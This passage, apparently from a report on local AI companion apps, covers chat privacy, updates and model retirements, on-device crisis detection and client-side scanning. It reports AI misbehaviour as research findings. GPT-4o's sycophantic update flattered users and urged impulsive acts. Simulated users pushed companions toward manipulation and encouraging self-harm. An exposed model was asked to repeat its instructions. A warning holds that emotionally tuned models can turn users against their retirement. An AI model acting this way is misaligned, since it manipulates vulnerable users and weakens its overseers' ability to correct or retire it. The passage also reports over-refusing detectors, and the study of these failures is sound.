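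In the researchers' data, local use was higher in countries with slower internet connections. They suggest that people with poor connections have more reason to run a chatbot locally. A simpler explanation is that many respondents thought an app installed on their phone counted as local, in which case even the 6% may be too high.

The survey is more useful on why people choose local models. Among respondents who used both local and hosted models, 59% gave availability as a reason and 50% gave privacy. Yet this group was more open with hosted chatbots about mental health. Only 20% had never told one anything about theirs, compared with 54% of people who used only hosted services. If their answers are reliable, most local use adds to hosted use rather than replacing it. Some enthusiasts also want a model that nobody else can change. A member of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, quoted in *Open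 AI in the Wild* (2026), complained that OpenAI kept "doing updates without my consent".

Download counts don't show how many people use local companions. One person may download the same model ten times, and automated systems download models with no user involved. *The ATOM Report* (2026) adds that an organisation may download a model once and run it for many people. Counts also don't separate people who want a companion from people who want help with code. The 43.1 million downloads of modified models could represent a few hundred thousand people or many millions, and only some of them would be using a companion. Local companions are probably a small minority of all companions, because hosted ones are easier to set up, but no survey has measured their share.

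### Who can still read the chats

Some software that looks local sends messages to outside servers. SillyTavern can connect to a hosted model or to one on the user's computer, and the interface looks much the same either way. Of the applications that 10a Labs counted, 77 used a model from the company Venice.ai or connected to its hosted service, and 110 mentioned the messaging service Telegram. A message to a Telegram bot passes through Telegram's servers even if the model runs on the user's own computer.

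A simple way to test whether a companion runs entirely on the device is to turn off the internet connection and see if it still answers. The test doesn't rule out telemetry, which is software that reports to the publisher how people use an app, because the app could save its reports and send them when the connection returns. These reports may contain no messages and still show that someone opened a companion at three every morning for a week.

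A mistake in the settings can open a local model to strangers. In September 2025, the internet-scanning company Censys found 10,600 computers running Ollama that anyone on the internet could reach. According to Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025), about 1,500 of them answered when it sent two questions, one of which asked the model to repeat its instructions. A companion's instructions could include its character description. Saved chats are usually in a separate file, which this kind of access wouldn't necessarily expose.

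For many users, the person most likely to read their chats is someone at home. *AI's Next Safety Test* (D'Rosario, 2025) describes a person with an abusive partner who asks a chatbot how to leave safely and later finds the question saved in the sidebar, where anyone sharing the device can see it. D'Rosario wants hosted chatbots to have a button that switches to a neutral page and deletes the session. A local companion needs the same protection. Its publisher could also add a separate passcode and encrypt the history, but many programs that hobbyists use save chats as ordinary files.

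A parent who opens a chat file stored on the device can read everything in it, whereas a parent who receives an alert from OpenAI learns only that something may be wrong. Reading the file could out a gay teenager to a hostile family, but it could also be the only way anyone learns that a child is suicidal.

Malware on the computer can copy the same files, and a program or model from an unknown source may contain malware. Police who seize the device may find years of conversations in one place. Encrypting the disk helps while the device is locked, but much less once the user has unlocked it or someone else has the passcode.

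Automatic backups can undo much of the privacy benefit of running a companion locally. If the cloud company holds the key to the backup, it can read the history or hand it over to a court, much as a companion's provider could. A chat deleted from the phone may also remain in the backup. But without any backup, the companion's whole memory is lost if the phone breaks. The user can instead keep an encrypted copy on a second device, which works as long as nobody else knows the password and the user doesn't forget it.

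## Updates, withdrawals and models that cannot be recalled

A user who backs up a local companion can copy the model along with the chats. The copy keeps any faults the model has, whereas a provider can repair or withdraw a hosted companion overnight.

### How a correction reaches users

Suppose a developer discovers that its model encourages people to stop taking their medication. On a hosted service, the provider can replace the model or rewrite the system prompt, the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation. The next reply each user receives then comes from the corrected version.

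The publisher of a local app has to release a new version and wait for users to install it. Many phones install updates automatically, but some users turn this off, and a new model may be a download of several gigabytes. If a fifth of those still on the old version updated each week, 41% of users would still have it after four weeks, and 7% after twelve. New instructions for the same model are a much smaller download, and the app could fetch them whenever it goes online. A publisher could then change the companion almost as fast as a hosted provider can, without reading any chats.

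Someone who assembled their own companion has to hear about a better model, download it and prefer it to the one they know.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI had to repair GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, after an update made it sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

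OpenAI began releasing the ChatGPT update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday, it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version first and paying users got it later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The episode lasted about five days, and no user had to install anything.

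Central control also let the fault reach everyone in two days. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Its automated tests gave good results but did not measure sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

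Slow updates would have limited the damage. At the hypothetical rate above, a bad version withdrawn after five days would have reached only about 15% of users. But a publisher that can't see how people use its app might take longer than three days to notice the problem, and some of that 15% would keep the bad version for weeks.

### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. The company strengthened its age checks, but it also removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, worldwide without telling users. Companions that used to flirt now replied "let's change the subject". Users described heartbreak and rejection on Reddit, and moderators posted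 links to suicide prevention hotlines.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Posts with phrases that suggested mental health problems, such as "I want to die", rose from 4 of 3,072 before the update (0.13%) to 63 of 9,721 afterwards (0.65%). Distressed users may have had more reason to post, so the fivefold rise doesn't measure how many people became unwell. The researchers also read 100 posts about serious problems such as depression. Only 34 of the 100 explicitly described mental health struggles, but 32 of the 100 attributed such struggles to changes in the companion.

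On 24 March Replika let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version. To test whether such an option helps, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine that an update had made their companion cold. Users' ratings of their mourning averaged 51 on a 100-point scale if they could not restore the original, and 39 if they could. In a separate experiment, an update that only improved the companion's command of language raised mourning from 14 to 21. People may misjudge how they would react to a real update, but the results suggest that users can feel a loss even when an update improves their companion.

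Users of a local companion can always go back, provided they kept the old file.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. According to the release notes, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, ChatGPT would automatically switch existing conversations to the nearest GPT-5 model. Users protested, and within days OpenAI promised to keep GPT-4o for paying customers, according to Fortune (2026).

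On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that retiring the model would let it concentrate on the models most people use, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That is several hundred thousand people on a service with hundreds of millions of users.

People who used a companion in ChatGPT had 15 days' notice. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, developers who build on its models get at least six months' notice for a generally available model, unless safety or legal compliance requires faster action. A company running a customer service bot therefore gets far more time to prepare than someone who talks to a companion in ChatGPT every night.

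### Services that close

Two mental health chatbots, Earkick and Youper, disappeared from app stores in April 2026 while researchers were testing them for Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps*. Their companies had reported more than three million users in total. Neither company gave notice, an explanation or a referral to other care, though a therapist who abandoned patients this way would risk a malpractice suit.

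Youper disappeared shortly after Common Sense Media sent the companies its preliminary findings. The testers had found that the consumer apps missed signs of eating disorders, mania and psychosis, so the withdrawals may have removed a danger as well as a source of support. Removing an app from a store doesn't necessarily disable copies already on people's phones, but a hosted companion stops working when the company turns off its servers.

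Such losses are fairly common. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company changed or ended people's companions. Eight were complete shutdowns. Fifteen of the 30 cases were for safety or regulatory reasons, and 11 were for commercial or organisational ones. In 22 cases, users got no practical help with the transition, such as a way to export their conversations.

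For 19 of these events, the researchers compared Reddit posts from the 90 days before with those from the two weeks after, using unrelated forums to account for general trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately. Several kinds of distress rose more when the change removed something the relationship depended on. But apart from shutdowns and other complete losses of access, Do and colleagues included only changes that had already provoked a documented backlash, so their results can't show how users react to an ordinary update.

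One company in the study, Embodied, made a companion robot for children called Moxie. It shut down after a funding round collapsed, but it did leave users with OpenMoxie, a project intended to preserve the robot's basic functions without the company's cloud service.

### Whether users moved to local models

Most of the available accounts of users who lost a hosted companion describe moves to another company, though some users moved to local models. Six participants interviewed for *Large Language Lovers* (2026) had moved companions from ChatGPT, five to Claude, Grok, Le Chat or Gemini and one to local models. PC Gamer's *People with AI partners are looking for a 'new home'* (2026) found that users preparing for GPT-4o's retirement mostly recommended Claude. One popular guide suggested Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had guaranteed only until 24 November 2026, so users could face another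 retirement within ten months.

Many people asked for a model they could keep. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o and used a language model to sort them, though checks on its accuracy are still incomplete. It found 976 posts calling for long-term preservation or independent use, including open weights and local copies. Only 1,331 were mainly about alternatives of any kind. The posts can't show how many people switched. A petition update titled *999* announced that campaigners were building local assistants to replace GPT-4o, but gave no number of users.

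In China, several providers restricted or retired user-made companions before new national rules took effect in July 2026. In *When AI Companions Disappear*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 89 discussions about this on the social network RedNote. Some users tried to rebuild their companions locally. Others lacked the equipment or skill, including one who was advised to try it but said they had no computer.

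Rebuilding often failed to bring back the same companion, wherever it ran. Users copied character descriptions and chat histories, but a different model might not draw on the shared past or speak as the old one had. One user described the move as losing a lover for a second time, although others felt their companion had returned. Users of GPT-4o faced the same difficulty because OpenAI had not released the model's weights. Switching to a local model after a loss can't recover the old companion, but it protects the new one from a provider's later decisions.

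### Why nobody can recall released weights

Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer has no connection to the copy. To recall the model, the developer would have to find and delete every copy, including backups and the compressed and modified versions that others have published, but nobody has a list of them.

During the GPT-4o rollback, the Marketing AI Institute quoted a commentator, Roetzer, as saying of an open-source model that "you can't roll these things back". This is true for the developer, but users can roll back their own copy at any time, though they would first have to recognise that the newer model is worse.

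### What partial remedies can do

**Signed updates** let an app check that a new version came from the publisher and that nobody has altered it. The publisher signs each version with a secret key, and the app checks the signature with a matching public key. Without this check, an attacker could send out a harmful model disguised as a safety update. But users may still not install a signed update, and a genuine update can still be bad, as OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o was.

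An **expiry date** puts pressure on users to update. The app checks the date and won't start if its model is too old. The check has to be in the app because a file of weights can't check the time or prevent itself from being run. A user can get around it by changing the clock, editing the app or loading the model into another program. Expiry also removes much of the benefit of a local companion. If the publisher goes bankrupt and nobody issues a new version, every user loses the companion on the same day, some perhaps in the middle of a crisis. A safer design would show a warning after the date and keep the companion running.

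**Licence terms** can forbid dangerous uses or require anyone who distributes the model to include certain safeguards. They work best against a company that publishes an app under its own name, because the model's developer can find it and sue. They do little about private use, which the developer can't see. Some licences also rule out a recall. Apache 2.0, which many developers use for open-weight models, grants an expressly irrevocable copyright licence.

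**Removal from download sites** stops new users from finding the model in the usual place. This could protect a teenager who follows an old guide and finds a dead link. Existing copies remain, and anyone who has one can upload it elsewhere under another name. The thousands of compressed and modified models on Hugging Face show how quickly copies multiply. Removing the original can make matters worse if most of the remaining copies lack safety training.

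**Warnings in the software that runs models** could reach people who already have a faulty model. A program such as Ollama could download a list of faulty models' digital fingerprints and check the user's files against it locally, so nobody else would learn which models the user has. But compressing or modifying a model changes its fingerprint, so the list would miss altered copies. Computers that stay offline wouldn't receive the list, and users could ignore the warning or choose a program without one. The software makers would also have to agree on who decides that a model is faulty.

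Several of these measures together could repair most copies of a finished app within weeks. When a provider has released only the model's weights, the measures can reduce new downloads and warn some existing users, but they can't guarantee that anyone stops using the model.

### A stable companion or a repaired one

Users' attachment is a reason to avoid needless changes, but it can also make a harmful companion harder to repair. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment a safety concern. But users would also protest losing a companion that did them good, so their protests don't show whether it was harmful. Their approval isn't reliable evidence either, since people who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o seemed to like it.

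OpenAI tried a compromise in September 2025, when ChatGPT began to pass some sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. The companion remained available, but another model could take over when the user was most upset. Wu counted 5,746 posts that demanded an end to this or similar interventions, about a fifth of all posts that made a demand.

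The case for changing a companion without users' consent is strongest when the fault could contribute to a death and users are unlikely to notice it. It is much weaker when a provider retires a model because few people use it. OpenAI already makes roughly this distinction in the notice it gives developers. Providers could do the same for companion users by giving months of warning before an ordinary retirement and acting immediately on a dangerous fault.

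Providers could also release a retired model's weights, as some GPT-4o users asked. Those users could then keep their companion indefinitely if they had a powerful enough computer. But the release would make the model's faults permanent, and anyone could remove its safety training.

The publisher of a local app can avoid part of this conflict by updating the crisis instructions separately and letting users keep the old model. That would keep most of the companion's personality while improving what it says to someone who wants to die. A fault such as sycophancy affects ordinary conversations too, so to fix it the publisher would have to replace the model or persuade users to give up a companion that agrees with them.

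## Crisis detection that stays on the device

A publisher that updates a local app's crisis instructions separately from its model can also update a crisis detector separately. The detector is a small program that runs beside the companion, looks for signs of danger and acts on them without telling the publisher. Nothing leaves the phone unless the user has agreed beforehand to let the app contact someone they chose.

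### From a message to an alert

Suppose a user has been telling a local companion for a week that they feel like a burden, and tonight writes that they have given away their guitar. The app passes this message and the recent turns to a classifier. It could also keep a daily score to detect a slow decline. Data from a watch might add less than expected. *On-Device Language Models for Privacy-Preserving Stress Prediction* (Soyebo, Donawa and colleagues, 2026) found that sensor readings predicted stress only marginally better than people's own reports.

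The classifier should be separate from the companion's model. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) reports that Ash, a chatbot for mental health support, has a classifier that reads only what the user writes and shows a banner with crisis resources when it confirms a risk. A chatbot that has started agreeing with a hopeless user therefore can't affect the score. But Ash's classifier can't tell whether a bare "yes" answers a question about dinner or about suicide. A companion's classifier would probably work better if it read both sides of the conversation.

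If the score crosses a threshold, a slower second check can remove some false alarms. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) describe a system like this that they built at the health company Sword Health. Its classifier reads the whole conversation, and a reasoning model then rechecks any flagged message for metaphor, exaggeration or talk about the past. A phone could run the second check on the companion's own model, which is already in memory, but a small model may do it badly.

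When a flag is confirmed, the app adds instructions telling the companion's model to ask about the danger directly and offer crisis resources. In the Sword Health test, psychologists rated replies to simulated users with and without such instructions. With them, the estimated chance of a proper response rose from 28% to 88% for the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B, and from 63% to 89% for GPT-5-chat. Qwen, the weaker model, gained more, which is encouraging for local companions, but a model of its size needs about 14 GB of memory even when compressed to 4 bits.

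The app also shows a local helpline. It can store a list of numbers for every country and choose one based on the phone's region setting, without sending the user's location anywhere. The list will go out of date, but replacing it takes only a small download.

The last step is an alert to someone the user chose while they were well, such as a sister, who agreed to be contacted. If the score crosses a second, higher threshold, the phone shows a warning and a countdown, then sends her a fixed message that asks her to check in and includes nothing from the chat. Similarly, if an Apple Watch wearer doesn't respond after a hard fall, the watch calls emergency services and then messages the wearer's emergency contacts.

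Ordinary apps have less freedom to do this. An Android app can send a text by itself if it has permission, though Google restricts which apps in its store may request that permission. An iPhone app can prepare the text, but the user has to press send. To send alerts automatically from iPhones, a publisher would need a server to pass them on. That server would not need the chat, but it would receive a signal that this user's phone had raised an alarm.

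### What researchers have measured

Three teams have run detectors on real phones: Wei, Zhou and Wang (2025, *MoPHES*), Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025, *Menta*), and Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024, *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*). Liao, Li and colleagues (2026, *CompanionSafe*) trained a detector called CompanionGuard but did not report running it on a phone. They are a different group from the one that tested Replika and Character.AI with simulated suicidal users. The table also includes the Sword Health system and the smallest model that Ren and colleagues tested on real Replika conversations.

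| Detector | Parameters | What it judges | Test data | Result | False alarms | Run on a phone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoPHES | 0.5 billion | The user's depression and anxiety | 200 samples | 63% accuracy for depression, 80.5% for anxiety | Not reported | Yes |
| Menta | 4 billion | Stress, depression and suicide risk | Reddit posts | 35% to 60% accuracy on three suicide-risk tasks | Not reported | Yes |
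| Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 | 1.1 billion | Whether a message or reply breaks a safety policy | Meta's internal test | F1 of 0.904 in English | 8.4% | Yes |
| Sword Health's system | Not reported | The user's risk to themselves or others | 400 simulated conversations | Caught 92% of risky conversations | 15% | No |
| CompanionGuard | 8 billion | The companion's latest reply | 857 simulated examples | 73.5% accuracy | 27% | No |
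| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | The whole conversation | 2,123 Replika conversations | 53% accuracy | 3% | No |

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The rows can't be ranked because the tests differ so much.

None of the three detectors that ran on phones has been shown to recognise a suicidal user reliably. MoPHES, by Wei and colleagues, shows that a phone can run such a system fast enough. It consists of two 280 MB models, one that chats and one that rates the user's condition after every five turns. On a Xiaomi 13 Ultra, a rating took 4.2 seconds. But MoPHES has no category for suicide risk, and an unbalanced test set makes its accuracy look better than it is. Of the 200 test samples, 144 showed moderate anxiety, so always answering "moderate" would have been right 72% of the time. Only nine samples showed neither of the conditions it rates, far too few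 to measure false alarms. Wei and colleagues also measured accuracy on a server instead of on the phone.

GPT-4.1 scored the chat model's replies slightly lower on average when the model's instructions included the rating (7.70 out of 10, compared with 8.05 without it). A small model may not respond appropriately when told that a user is severely depressed, so it needs good crisis instructions as well as a detector.

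Menta, which used about 3 GB of memory on an iPhone 15 Pro Max, was 82% accurate at recognising stress but did badly on suicide risk. It was right 60% of the time when telling suicidal posts from depressed ones, where guessing would have scored about 50%. When judging whether a Reddit user showed any sign of suicide risk, it was right 51% of the time, compared with 73% and 87% for two larger models. Flagging every user would have been right 78% of the time. Zhang and colleagues had trained Menta to do equally well on common and rare categories, which can lower accuracy on a lopsided sample, but that hardly excuses such a poor result.

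Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 is a guard model, trained to judge whether a message or reply breaks a safety policy. Meta compressed it to 440 MB, and on a Motorola phone it began to answer within 2.5 seconds. In English, its false-alarm rate was about twice that of the 8-billion-parameter version, and in German the rate reached 13.5%.

Guard models are getting better for their size. *GLiGuard* (2026) has 0.3 billion parameters and came within 1.7 F1 points of the best model at detecting harmful prompts, which has 7 billion. Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, trained small models to imitate Llama Guard 3 8B. One wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.8% for Llama Guard, and another took 24 milliseconds per request on an ordinary processor. Training can matter more than size. In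 *Exstill* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter guard raised false alarms on 9.8% of items in one test, while another guard of the same size did so more than twice as often.

Guard models check for broken rules, but a user in crisis usually breaks none. In the scheme that Cruz Filho and colleagues used, the self-harm category covers encouraging suicide or explaining how to do it. Someone who writes that everybody would be better off without them does neither. A publisher that installed a well-rated guard model could easily mistake it for crisis detection.

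Some detectors are built specifically for crises. In *MindGuard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on whole mental health conversations. The best version would score a random risky message higher than a random safe one about 98% of the time. ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* describes a lightweight open model from the Canadian research institute Mila. The model was nearly perfect on 1,200 synthetic examples but caught about 89% of a smaller set of indirect and coded ones. It can't yet follow a conversation over several turns.

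Indirect statements are hard for large hosted models as well. In a pilot study, Yesim Keskin gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 60 short statements, each in a new chat. The model offered a helpline to someone who had looked up the tallest building in their city. It responded to "I wonder about death lately, but not how or when it would happen" by explaining the biology of dying, including rigor mortis.

Detectors that score well in testing may also perform poorly in real use. Zhang and Ren report in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails* that self-harm detectors trained on human text from sources such as social media deteriorate so much once deployed that false refusals make them almost unusable.

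The Sword Health system has the strongest results on whole conversations. It never labelled one as self-harm when no psychologist had, and its false alarms concerned harm to others. It was weaker on single messages, catching 57% of the risky ones and wrongly flagging 4% of the safe ones. At that rate, someone who sends 50 messages a day could trigger two false flags. In about a fifth of the risky conversations, its first flag came at least two turns after the point where the psychologists identified the risk.

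### Checking what the companion is about to say

A detector can also check the companion's replies before the user sees them. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues used simulated users to push ten models towards harmful behaviour, such as manipulation or encouraging self-harm. On average, 10% of one-turn conversations became unsafe, compared with 28% of seven-turn ones, which is a reason to keep checking replies throughout a conversation.

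They then trained CompanionGuard on the failures. It was far more accurate than Llama Guard 3 8B, the model they started from, which scored 49%. But an app that rewrote every reply CompanionGuard flagged would rewrite more than one in four acceptable replies. CompanionGuard's F1 score also fell from 0.77 on simulated conversations to 0.59 on the Replika conversations that Ren and colleagues collected. On a phone, it would need 4 GB of memory on top of what the companion uses.

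Ren and colleagues found that false alarm rates varied widely across 20 models. Mistral Medium 3 wrongly flagged 90% of the 465 harmless conversations, Llama 3 8B flagged 52% and GPT-4o 25%. Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on many phones, had the lowest rate. It was also the most precise on self-harm and suicide. Of the conversations it put in that category, 93% belonged there, while 17 of the models scored 80% or lower. But it missed many cases, and its overall accuracy of 53% implies that it put only about four in ten of the harmful conversations in the right category.

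A cautious model like this would suit deciding when to alert a contact, while a more sensitive one could decide when to show a helpline. However, Ren and colleagues used the version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before it answers, which would be slow on a phone. Their self-harm category also includes harm that the companion acts out.

### Apple's Communication Safety

Apple already has a detector of this kind on many children's phones. Its Communication Safety feature checks pictures for nudity on the device. Apple introduced it in the Messages app in December 2021. In 2023 it extended the feature to videos and other ways of sharing, and turned it on by default for children under 13. When the feature detects nudity, it blurs the picture, warns the child, and offers advice and a way to message an adult they trust. Apple doesn't learn that the phone detected anything.

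Apple's original plan, announced in August 2021, would also have let parents of children under 13 receive an alert if the child viewed or sent such a picture anyway. Critics warned that this could endanger children with abusive parents, for example by revealing that a child was gay. Apple removed the alert before release, so the child now decides whether to tell anyone.

Communication Safety shows that a large company can put a detector on children's phones by default and receive no reports from it. It is weaker evidence that crisis detection would work. A single picture usually contains everything the detector needs, whereas signs of suicidal intent may be spread over weeks of conversation. Mistakes are also harder to undo in crisis detection, because a child can get past a wrongly blurred picture with a tap or two, but nobody can take back a message telling a user's sister that something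 may be wrong.

### When the user switches it off

The user owns the phone and can turn the detector off or install a companion without one. For adults, this control is largely the purpose of keeping detection on the device. People who know they can stop the alerts may be more willing to enable them and to be honest with the companion afterwards.

A user might still turn the detector off during a crisis. The publisher could delay the change by two days for users who choose this in advance, so that it takes effect only if they still want it then. A parent's passcode could protect the setting for a child. A user who can edit the app can get around either measure.

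The design offers almost nothing to third parties. Someone planning an attack is unlikely to name a contact or to leave the detector on.

### Alerts that no trained person has checked

OpenAI's reviewers can stop a false alarm before a contact is notified. With on-device detection, only the user can do this, during the countdown. This works well for a novelist whose character wants to die, but a user who does want to die and doesn't want to be stopped can cancel a correct alert just as easily.

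The app can reduce the harm of false alarms by requiring much stronger evidence to send an alert than to change a reply. If someone talks to a companion once a day, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would send nearly four false alerts a year. A sister who has received four false alerts may not take the fifth alert seriously. At 0.1%, she would get about one false alert every three years. None of the detectors in the table has shown an error rate that low on real conversations, so for now a safer default would be to prepare the message and ask the user to send it.

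### What the maker can learn

If the detector misses a suicidal user, the publisher won't find out. The publisher can test the detector on clinicians' transcripts before release, and afterwards it can collect statistics that don't reveal any one user's answer.

One such method is randomised response. Once a month, each phone answers the question of whether a crisis notice appeared. Before sending the answer, it reverses it with a probability of one quarter. If π is the true share of phones that showed a notice, the share of "yes" answers, *q*, will be about:

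*q* = ¾π + ¼(1 − π) = ¼ + ½π

The publisher can then calculate π = 2*q* − ½. If 25.5% of the phones answer "yes", about 1% of them showed a notice. A "yes" from a particular phone reveals little, because at that rate there is only a 3% chance that a notice appeared on it. Apple has used related methods since 2016 to learn, for example, which emoji are popular.

The noise makes the method useless for a small publisher. With 100,000 phones, an estimate of 1% has a margin of error of about half a percentage point. With 10,000, the margin is 1.7 points, larger than the estimate. Even with a million phones, the publisher could not reliably distinguish a rate of 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate for explicit signs of suicidal planning, from zero. The publisher also has to limit how often each phone answers, since anyone who averaged enough answers from one phone could work out the true answer. Cryptographic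 methods that show the publisher only the total need less noise, but they require a server and more complicated software.

These statistics count notices, so they leave out the people the detector missed. To estimate that number roughly, an app could run a larger, slower detector overnight while the phone charges, and add to the statistics how often the two detectors disagree. Users could also choose to donate a conversation that went wrong. People who survive a crisis and are willing to share it may not be typical, but the publisher could learn more from a few real missed cases than from the totals.

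### When the contact is the danger

The person a user names to receive crisis alerts may be violent, or may become violent later. An abuser who receives an alert learns that the user is vulnerable and has been confiding in an AI companion. Leaving the chat out of the alert helps, but the abuser may demand to see the phone.

The app can avoid suggesting a partner or parent by default, ask the user every few months whether to keep the chosen contact, and let them remove a contact without notifying that person. It could also ask which of several contacts to message before sending an alert. These measures don't protect someone whose partner controls the phone and set up the app. That partner could probably read the chats anyway, but with an alert they would learn of a crisis without having to look. For teenagers, an app that only allowed parents as contacts would bring back the problem that led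 Apple to drop its alert.

An unrelated system also called *MindGuard* (2024) runs a model on the user's device and is designed to notify mental health institutions when it detects a risk. This avoids alerting an abusive relative, and a professional may respond better than a frightened friend. But the user no longer chooses who finds out, and an institution would need enough staff to handle every false alarm.

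### Which parts of Trusted Contact need a server

Most of what OpenAI's Trusted Contact does could happen on a phone.

| Function | Trusted Contact | On the device | Is a server needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect talk of self-harm | OpenAI's software reads the chat | A smaller classifier reads it | No |
| Invite the contact | OpenAI sends an invitation | The user sends a text and records the answer | No |
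| Warn the user and suggest what to say | ChatGPT does this | The app does this | No |
| Have a trained person check the flag | A small team reviews it, usually within an hour if OpenAI meets its aim | Nobody does, unless the user shares the chat | Yes |
| Notify the contact | OpenAI sends an email, text or app notice | Some Android apps can send a text; on an iPhone the user presses send | Only for automatic alerts on some phones |
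| Let the contact withdraw | The contact ends the arrangement | The contact tells the user or blocks the messages | No |
| Learn from missed cases | OpenAI can study the chats it stores | The publisher gets statistics and donated chats | Yes |

A user in crisis would miss the trained reviewer most. When the detector raises a flag, an app could partly replace the reviewer by offering to send the last few messages to a crisis counsellor. The user would give up privacy for one conversation instead of all of them, but someone who most needs a second opinion might well refuse.

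## End-to-end encryption, device scanning and sealed cloud processing

A detector on the user's phone that alerts nobody, or only a contact the user chose, leaves the user in control. The same software could report to a company or the police without the user's consent. Governments, child-protection groups and cryptographers have argued about such reporting for years, mostly in relation to private messages between people. Only part of their argument applies to AI companions, because a companion has to read the user's messages to answer them.

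### What encryption hides

WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption, which means the sender's phone encrypts each message so that only the recipient's phone can decrypt it. Staff at the company running the service can't read the messages, and neither can a hacker who copies its database. The encryption also prevents the company from recognising a picture of a child being abused.

Levy and Robinson (2022), in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, write that encryption breaks many of the measures platforms use against child abuse. Both were senior technical experts at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Child Safety in Europe's *Balancing Cybersecurity, Privacy and Child Protection in detecting Child Sexual Abuse* (2025), an advocacy paper, says Facebook's abuse reports have fallen 40% since the platform introduced encryption. Companies will certainly report fewer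 pictures when they can't see them, but some of the fall may be due to a change in counting, because the American clearing house for such reports began letting companies bundle related ones in 2024.

Client-side scanning would restore some detection. Software on the phone checks content before encryption or after decryption and reports matches to the company or an authority. The encryption still works, but it no longer guarantees that only the sender and recipient learn what a message contains.

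### Apple's 2021 plan

In August 2021 Apple announced a detailed design for scanning photographs before users uploaded them to iCloud, its storage service. The iPhone would calculate a fingerprint of each photograph that resizing or slight editing would not change. It would compare this with the fingerprints of known abuse images supplied by child-protection organisations, and attach an encrypted result to the upload. Apple could decrypt the results only once an account had about 30 matches. A reviewer would then check the pictures before Apple closed the account and reported it.

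The 30-match threshold protected innocent users very well. If one harmless photograph in a million matched by accident, and these errors were independent, someone with 10,000 photographs would have about a 1% chance of one false match but practically no chance of 30.

The fingerprints were easier to attack. Within two weeks, programmers had extracted the fingerprinting software from an iPhone and made a meaningless grey image with the same fingerprint as a photograph of a dog. Someone could in principle use such images to incriminate another person, although Apple had planned a second check on its servers to catch forgeries.

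Apple postponed the plan in September 2021. Martin (2026) writes in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that the company "quietly shelved" it in 2022 after the criticism. Apple later said that scanning everyone's stored photographs would give thieves new ways to steal data, and that searching for one kind of content would invite demands to search for others.

### The case against scanning and the case for it

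In *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), Abelson, Anderson and 12 other well-known researchers in cryptography and computer security argued that client-side scanning can fail and that people can evade or abuse it. Unlike a wiretap, which normally targets a suspect, a scanner on every phone searches everyone. Determined offenders can alter their pictures or use another app, so the people still being scanned are mostly innocent. The scanner also gives hackers something new to attack.

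Their most important objection is that the phone's owner can't check what the scanner is looking for. A fingerprint doesn't reveal the picture it came from, so the owner can't tell whether the list contains only images of child abuse or also, for example, a banned political poster. A government that wanted to find such posters could do so with the existing system, just by getting its own entries onto the list.

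Child-protection groups reply that doing nothing also harms people. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images and gets them removed, proposes checking pictures before encryption and blocking known abuse images. IWF's *Europe in ‘last chance saloon’* presents this as a way to stop the images spreading without breaking encryption. An app that blocked a picture without telling anyone would avoid much of the surveillance that Abelson and colleagues fear. But somebody would still control the list of known images, and the police would learn nothing about the sender.

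Companies' reports help the police. According to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*, the head of the EU's police agency had "grave concerns" in March 2026 about losing them. The case for scanning is strongest for known abuse images, because each one shows a crime against a real child, is illegal in almost any context, and may harm the victim again whenever someone shares it.

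### Where the EU and UK proposals stand

In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order companies to scan private messages, including encrypted ones. Critics call the proposal "Chat Control". In late 2025 the national governments dropped compulsory scanning from their version and kept voluntary scanning, as CADE's *EU states strike deal on chat-scanning law* reports.

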